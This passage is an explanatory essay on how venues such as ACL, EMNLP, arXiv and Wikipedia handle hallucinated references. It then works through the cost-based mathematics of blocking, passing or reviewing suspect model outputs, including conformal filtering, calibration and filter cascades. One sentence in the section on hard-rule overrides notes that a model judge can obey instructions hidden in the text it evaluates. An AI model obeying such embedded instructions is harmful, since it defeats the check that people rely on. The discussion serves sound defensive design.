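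EMNLP rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors on these grounds. Its rule is more lenient than GPTZero's software, which counts even a single real title with the wrong authors as "fake". EMNLP required three such errors, presumably because people also make mistakes with author lists.

It is also narrower than the policy that GPTZero had announced, under which any unverifiable reference could lead to rejection and bar all the authors from EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. "Unverifiable" could include a genuine report that nobody has digitised. According to Paperpal, the authors could not bring the rejected papers to the 2026 conference, and the organisers referred the cases to an ethics committee but recommended further limits for 2027 only for 35 authors who had several papers rejected. EACL, a related conference, has kept the broader wording for 2027, with a possible bar for that year and the next.

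ACL, the association behind several of these conferences, had already accepted papers for its own 2026 conference when an automated system flagged suspicious citations in the final versions. ACL states that program chairs and senior area chairs reviewed every flagged citation to confirm that the cited work did not exist. It then rejected more than 100 accepted papers, although it knew that some authors might already have booked travel. ACL's leadership later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, and ACL's statement mentions no ban.

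ACL's statement treats a non-existent reference as a violation whether a person or a model wrote it, and ACL did not try to establish which had invented the references. The association's ethics policy supports this by requiring every author to accept responsibility for the accuracy of the whole paper. The chairs therefore only had to determine whether each reference existed, which they could usually do with a search.

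arXiv has set itself a harder task. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has done so. 404 Media lists his examples of such evidence. They include hallucinated references and leftover comments from a chatbot, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. Tay notes that Dietterich posted the policy in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

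A moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, according to an email from Dietterich quoted by Slashdot. One offence is enough for a ban, but the author can appeal.

A leftover chatbot comment is strong evidence that nobody read the text closely. An invented reference is weaker evidence that a model wrote it, because authors also copy bad references from each other, as may have happened with the wrong citation that Xu and colleagues found in 16 papers. An invented reference may still show that the author didn't check it, and Dietterich wrote in a thread reproduced by FlowingData (2026) that each author is responsible for the contents however they were generated. But a moderator needs more than a failed search for the reference to establish that the author used a language model without checking its output.

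The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026 screened papers for authorship rather than accuracy. It required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and used a text detector called Pangram to find those who hadn't. Pangram divides a paper into passages and measures the share that it classifies as AI-generated. The chairs shortened the passages from about 300 words to about 100, which made the test less likely to overstate AI use but also less likely to detect it. A score of at least 0.9 was enough for rejection, while lower-scoring papers were rejected only if there was other evidence, such as a false or missing declaration about AI use. NeurIPS (2026) reports 178 rejections, normally without appeal, and 123 requests for evidence of human work. Authors who received a request had to supply a version history and show that the AI's edits had added no new substance. Because the screening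 didn't check accuracy, it could reject a paper with no errors and pass a human-written one full of false claims.

Most of the criticism of these procedures concerns the penalty rather than the finding. After GPTZero scanned its 2025 papers, NeurIPS did not dispute that the references were wrong, but it told Fortune (2026) that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, an author who had read a paper might have given a model a partial description of it and asked for a formatted reference, and the model might have garbled the details. Dietterich takes nearly the opposite view, that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

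How much a faulty reference counts against a paper depends on the error and on what the reference supports. A reference with a garbled author list is weak evidence against otherwise sound experiments. An invented study cited for a central claim is much stronger evidence, because the claim may have no support at all. Chairs can tell these cases apart only by reading the sentence that cites the reference, which a check of the reference list alone doesn't require.

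Reactions to arXiv's ban divide in the same way. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that some scholars consider a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, which produce papers for sale, and pointed out that authors can appeal.

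Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the policy at scale. Thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few, the ban may deter few people. If it caught one offender in 20, the average penalty per offence would be about 18 days. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderation, so many cases may never reach a section chair. According to The Next Web, arXiv also relies on volunteer moderators, whose system was not designed to find machine-written material in bulk.

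An appeal needs to separate doubt about the finding from doubt about the penalty. An author who says "this paper exists" is disputing the finding, and a copy of the paper settles the question. ICLR's appeal channel was for errors of this kind. An author who says "I made one formatting mistake" accepts the finding but disputes the penalty, so searching for the reference again won't help. ACL's decision on resubmission settled what would happen to the papers without reopening the findings. If a form offers only "uphold" or "overturn", a panel that wants to shorten a ban may have to declare a fake reference acceptable.

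Wikipedia acts on much the same evidence as arXiv but with less procedure. Since August 2025, the English edition has allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual discussion of about a week if it shows plain signs that someone posted a language model's output without reviewing it. These signs include text addressed to the chatbot's user, references that don't exist, and citations to works unrelated to the subject. An editor can nominate the page, and an administrator decides alone.

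The rule is still cautious about what counts as evidence. One dead link or faulty ISBN is not conclusive, because people mistype and web pages disappear, and a style that resembles a chatbot's is not enough by itself. For references, the rule requires more evidence than EMNLP's, under which one non-existent title was sufficient. Wikipedia doesn't need a second confirmation because a wrong decision does less damage. It removes the page without removing its author, and an administrator can restore the page in minutes if the author shows that the sources are real. A researcher who wins an appeal against arXiv may already have lost weeks in which nobody could read the paper there.

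## Choosing between blocking, passing and sending for review

The contrast between Wikipedia and arXiv suggests that the right response to a suspicious output depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm would come from blocking a correct output or passing a wrong one. An operator who can roughly estimate these can calculate when to block, pass or pay for a review.

### Thresholds from three costs

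Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a false block. Passing the output costs M if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, so the expected cost is p × M. Blocking costs B if the output is right, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > B ÷ (B + M)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false block, the operator should block any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. The operator should therefore block even an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, because its 10% chance of being wrong is above the threshold.

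Now add a reviewer who is always right and costs R per output. Review is cheaper than passing when p is above R ÷ M, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − R ÷ B. If R is 2, the operator should:

- pass the output if p is below 0.02
- send it for review if p is between 0.02 and 0.80
- block it if p is above 0.80.

At p = 0.5, for example, the expected loss is 50 for passing, 5 for blocking and 2 for review. Review is worth using for some outputs as long as R is below M × B ÷ (M + B), which is 9.1 here.

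The upper threshold, 1 − R ÷ B, does not contain M, because a reliable reviewer would stop the error too. When such a reviewer is available, the seriousness of a miss is therefore no reason to block automatically. The threshold depends only on the ratio of R, for a review, to B, for a false block. If B is 100 instead of 10, as it might be when a conference rejects a paper, automatic blocking requires p above 0.98.

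The idea of a third option comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) summarises the rule as declining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. Chow treated all errors as equally serious, and later researchers allowed some to count more than others, as the example above does.

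Many operators can't put a figure on the harm from a missed error, especially when the harm is to someone's reputation and review is measured in staff hours. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The operator can fix an acceptable error rate among the outputs that pass and pass as many as possible, or fix the share that must pass and minimise the errors among them. They prove that the best strategy in both cases, as when the losses are known, is to rank outputs by expected loss and set a cutoff. The operator still needs a good ranking, but can set the cutoff without putting a figure on reputational harm.

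### When reviewers err or the queue fills up

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer passes a share m of the wrong outputs and blocks a share f of the correct ones, review costs:

R + p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × B

The table shows how the thresholds move, with M = 100 and B = 10 throughout.

| Review available | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| R = 2, no mistakes | 0.02 | 0.80 |
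| R = 2, passes 10% of wrong outputs, blocks 5% of correct ones | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| R = 2, passes 30% of wrong outputs, blocks 5% of correct ones | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| R = 5, no mistakes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| R = 9, no mistakes | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Reviewer errors move the upper threshold much more than the lower one. At p = 0.5, a reviewer who passes 10% of wrong outputs lets through one wrong output in every 20 reviewed. The average loss from these misses is 5, which already equals the average loss from blocking. Worse reviewers strengthen the case for automatic blocking this much only because a miss carries a much larger loss than a false block here. If both carried a loss of 10, the same reviewer would lower the upper threshold only from 0.80 to 0.71.

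A long queue has a similar effect to a higher R, because an answer that arrives late is worth less. When reviewers can't take everything in the middle band, they should start with the outputs for which review saves most. The saving is the cost of blocking or passing, whichever is lower, minus the cost of review. With a perfect reviewer at R = 2, it is 1.0 at p = 0.03, 7.1 at p = 0.09 and 3.0 at p = 0.5. Reviewers should therefore start near 0.09, where blocking and passing are equally bad, and the operator can block or pass the rest automatically. Reviewers should start with the highest scores only when every unreviewed output will pass.

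### Where the probability comes from

These thresholds work only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of outputs given a probability of 0.3 are wrong. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) compares this to a weather forecaster whose 70% forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast.

A classifier's score is often not an accurate probability of error, even when the classifier ranks outputs well. Squaring every score, for example, would change 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.30 to 0.09 without changing the ranking or the AUROC. If outputs that score 0.95 are wrong only 40% of the time, an operator who reads the score as a probability will block them, for an average loss of 6 instead of 2 for review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is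 no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

An operator can calibrate a classifier by labelling a sample of outputs, grouping them by score and counting how many in each group are wrong. The sample has to come from the operator's own system, because p depends on the base rate of wrong outputs. Suppose a score corresponds to p = 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, on a test set in which half the outputs are wrong. For a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time, the operator has to multiply those odds by 0.02 ÷ 0.98, which gives about 0.08 to 1, or p = 0.075. An output with that score was close to being blocked automatically at p = 0.80, but the operator would now send it for review, or pass it if no reviewer is available.

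A rule gives no score, but we can still estimate the probability p that an output is wrong. For outputs the rule flags, p is its measured precision. For outputs it doesn't flag, p is the share that are wrong. Take the filter from the opening section, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. At a base rate of 2%, its precision is 27%, so flagged outputs should go to review, and unflagged outputs, with p = 0.002, can pass. At a base rate of 20%, its precision is 82%, just enough to block flagged outputs automatically when R is 2. But 2.6% of unflagged outputs are wrong, so unflagged outputs should go to review.

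Operators need to measure a rule's precision separately for each type of message it produces. Pooling flags for future publication dates with flags for records missing from one database, for example, gives a single precision figure that is inaccurate for both.

The number of examples needed depends on the threshold. If a rule's precision were only 80%, 14 randomly chosen flags would all be correct 4.4% of the time, so 14 correct flags in a row are reasonable evidence that precision is higher. For a threshold of 98%, the operator would need 149 in a row.

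### Conformal filtering

Conformal methods start from a target error rate and use labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it. They don't require calibrated scores. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the approach to language models by deleting doubtful claims from an answer until the rest was likely to be entirely correct. It works as follows:

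1. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring method rates how likely each claim is to be true. One such method counts how often the claim recurs when the model answers again.
2. People label the claims in a sample of answers as true or false.
3. For each answer in the sample, the software records the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A filter has to delete everything up to that score to make the answer fully correct.
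4. The software sorts these n scores from lowest to highest. To allow an error rate of α, it takes the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For each new answer, the filter keeps only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose the sample has nine answers, with highest false scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.62. The highest false score of a tenth answer from the same source is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall at any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than 0.62, in which case the filter deletes every false claim in that answer.

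The same nine answers are too few for a 5% error rate. The threshold would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the only safe choice is to delete everything. A 5% error rate needs at least 19 answers, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the worst score in the sample.

The guarantee is an average over questions, so an individual answer may have less than an 80% chance of being correct. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered biographies were correct less often when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. An operator could meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse for obscure people, who are also less likely to have a web page that corrects the error. The guarantee also depends on what the labels record. If they record only whether a source supports each claim, the guarantee covers groundedness but not truth.

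### How much correct content conformal filters delete

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests with GPT-4, filtering raised the share of fully correct biographies from less than a third to about 80%, but removed about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it produced a similar gain and removed about a tenth of the claims.

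Stricter targets involve much larger trade-offs. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, in a system that could search for more evidence before answering. The table shows the results at a 95% target.

| Question set | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Remaining answers that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
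| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, 65% of the answers were fully supported before filtering. The filter emptied 83% of answers, so it must have emptied many that contained no error. Only 89% of the remaining answers were fully supported, but the method counts an empty answer as correct, so the filter scored about 98% against a target of 95%.

The small sample explains some of the loss. Rehman and Yeh set each threshold from 30 labelled answers. At a 95% target, the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the sample, so a single error with a high score could make the filter remove most later answers. The labels may also contain errors, because GPT-6 Luna judged which of its own claims the evidence supported.

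Better scores let a filter keep more claims at the same target. Cherian and colleagues combined four scoring methods and kept 39% of the claims in medical answers at a 90% target, compared with 24% for a single method. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) combine scores from several language models and set separate thresholds for different groups of questions. Their filter multiplies the estimated probabilities that the claims are true, starting with the highest, and stops when the product gets too low. For example, three claims at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 have a product of 0.92. They report keeping substantially more claims than earlier methods while meeting the target within each group. The operator has to label enough examples from every group, which may be hard for rare subjects.

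### Why the guarantee fails when the data change

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new answer could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. Changing the model, the questions or even the settings can violate this condition.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller open models. Accuracy could then fall below the target, especially on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough such claims to the labelled sample brought accuracy back to the target, but left many more answers empty. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a filter calibrated on arithmetic also missed its 5% error target on a different set of mathematics problems, where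 its error rate was 14.8%.

The guarantee can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the quantization, which is how coarsely the model's numbers are stored. Their method returns a set of possible answers to a multiple-choice question that should include the right one 90% of the time. On one benchmark, the set included the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, but only 64% of the time on average when they differed, and 51% in the worst case. The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models and datasets. Engineers often change quantization to save memory, perhaps without knowing that someone else's filter depends on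 it.

As a precaution, an operator can check whether a new input resembles the calibration data before applying the filter. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a method for translating instructions into formal logic, sets aside unusual inputs for which it can offer no guarantee and treats them separately from ordinary inputs with weak evidence. The check limits how many ordinary inputs it sets aside, but no such check can detect every change, so the operator still needs to label new samples regularly and after every model change.

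### Combining filters

Most operators use more than one filter, and it makes sense to put the cheapest first. In a cascade, exact rules settle the clear cases, a classifier handles most of the others, and a model judge or a person reviews only what remains. If a classifier costs $0.0001 per output and a model judge costs $0.02, judging 10,000 outputs costs $200. Running the classifier on all of them first and judging only the 10% it can't settle costs $21.

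Small classifiers are often good enough for the middle stage. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model filtered biographies about as well as a general language model that used more than 100 times as much computation.

The effect on accuracy depends on how the filters' verdicts combine. Suppose filter A has a recall of a and a false-positive rate of x, and filter B has rates of b and y. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

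- if either filter may block: recall = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)
- if both must agree: recall = a × b, false-positive rate = x × y.

But filters tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different model judges. The table applies that figure to two hypothetical filters at a base rate of 2%.

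| Combination | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| B alone | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Either may block, independent errors | 94% | 8.8% | 18% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 56% | 0.2% | 85% |
| Either may block, correlated errors | 90% | 7.8% | 19% |
| Both must agree, correlated errors | 60% | 1.2% | 50% |

If two mediocre filters make independent errors, blocking only the outputs that both flag is precise enough to meet the 0.80 threshold for automatic blocking. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.24, the combined false-positive rate is six times higher, and half of the blocked outputs are correct. Multiplying the two published rates misses this increase because it assumes independence. Operators can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same labelled sample and counting how often both are wrong on the same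 output.

A cascade also gains little accuracy when its judges make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared cheap classifiers with language models at scoring essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. On the cases where one classifier was most confidently wrong, they repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. Cascades from a classifier to a language model saved money but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The study did not test confabulation detection, but a language model that shared a classifier's errors would limit a cascade there too.

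Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models and models from the same developer make more similar errors, so the overlap in errors may grow as models improve.

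Filters that use different evidence, such as a registry lookup and a groundedness classifier, have less reason to fail on the same outputs.

### Hard rules that override a model

Some systems let fixed rules override a model's verdict. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a 2026 programming guide from a software company, has a language model classify a message as "safe", "review" or "block". Rules then check the message for banned words, phone numbers and email addresses. A match changes the verdict to "block", and the system keeps the model's reasoning for later inspection. In the guide's example, a rule blocks a product review containing an email address, although the model had classified it as harmless.

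Temporal lets a rule block something the model has passed, because a model can hallucinate or follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. Such instructions don't affect a rule that searches for an email address. A rule can never release something the model has blocked.

This is a case of "either may block", which adds the rule's false blocks to the model's. The rule makes few false blocks in Temporal's example because the policy forbids email addresses, so any address it finds is a violation. A missing registry record suggests a confabulation but doesn't prove it, so the operator needs to know how often the rule is right when the model disagrees with it. Suppose a rule flags 100 references, of which 95 are fake. The model also flags 90 of the fakes, but passes the other five and all five genuine references. The rule's overall precision is 95%, but it is only 50% in the ten cases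 where the override changes the outcome. At the thresholds above, those ten should go to a reviewer.

### The cost of writing rules and of judging cases

The discussion so far has assumed that the filters cost nothing to build. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines a similar problem in law, where both making and applying laws have costs. It compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content a judge settles when applying them to something that has already happened. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards usually cost more each time someone has to interpret or apply them.

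The choice therefore depends on how often a check is needed. Suppose a conference can build and test a reference lookup for $6,000, and checking a reference by hand takes $3 of a person's time. If running the lookup costs almost nothing, it pays for itself after 2,000 references, or about 40 papers with 50 references each. A special rule for references to untranslated court records might cost as much to write but apply only ten times a year, so it makes more sense to have a person check those. Rules also need upkeep when registries change their formats or models start making different errors, and an operator should add the cost of that work to the initial price.

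Kaplow's second argument is that people can follow a rule more easily because they can find out beforehand what it requires. An author who knows that a conference will reject any paper citing a non-existent title can look up every title before submitting. An instruction to "take proper care with references" gives much less guidance. Similarly, a coding assistant can check a package name against PyPI before suggesting it, but it can't find out in advance how a reviewer will judge it.

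Rules can be detailed, though people often object that they are crude. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when its content is settled, so a rule set in advance can contain many distinctions and a person judging case by case can apply a very simple test. When a lookup wrongly flags translated titles, its designers can add an exception if they expect it to come up often enough to justify the work.

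### Responses short of a full block

A filter can act on a high p without blocking the whole answer. A milder action does less harm when the answer is right, but usually prevents less harm when it is wrong.

A warning leaves the answer in place. Suppose a warning on a correct answer causes a loss of 1, because it annoys readers or makes them check needlessly, and half of readers avoid the harm when the answer is wrong. With M = 100, B = 10 and no reviewer, a warning is then the best choice for p between 0.02 and 0.15. If only one reader in ten heeds it, no value of p makes a warning better than both passing and blocking. Readers will probably heed warnings this rarely if the operator puts the same one under every answer.

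Deleting a single claim preserves the rest of the answer. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter removed a journalist's date of birth but kept a description of his career. This suits biographies and other lists of separate facts, but works badly for a calculation or an argument, where later steps depend on earlier ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy that maps the dependencies between claims, so that a filter keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it. Deletion can also make a true answer dangerous. For example, a filter should not reduce "Take two tablets, unless you are pregnant" to "Take two tablets" just because the classifier gave the warning a low confidence score.

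The operator can also keep more of the answer by accepting a weaker guarantee. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer. Their method kept almost all of it and reported a 63% chance that it contained no false claims. This is more informative than a nearly empty reply, but a patient may not know how to act on that probability.

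Another option is to have the model try again, perhaps with a web search or a note about the suspected error. This can fix an occasional mistake. But if the model can't answer the question correctly, each retry gives another false answer a chance to pass the filter. If the model is always wrong about a question and the filter catches 90% of errors independently on each attempt, the chance that a false answer passes is 27% within three attempts and 65% within ten. The operator should limit the number of retries and have the system abstain if they all fail.

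Abstaining with "I don't know" lowers the cost of a false block. If that cost falls from 10 to 2, the blocking threshold without review falls from 0.09 to 0.02. Review at a cost of 2 is then never worthwhile, because either abstaining or passing always has a lower expected cost.
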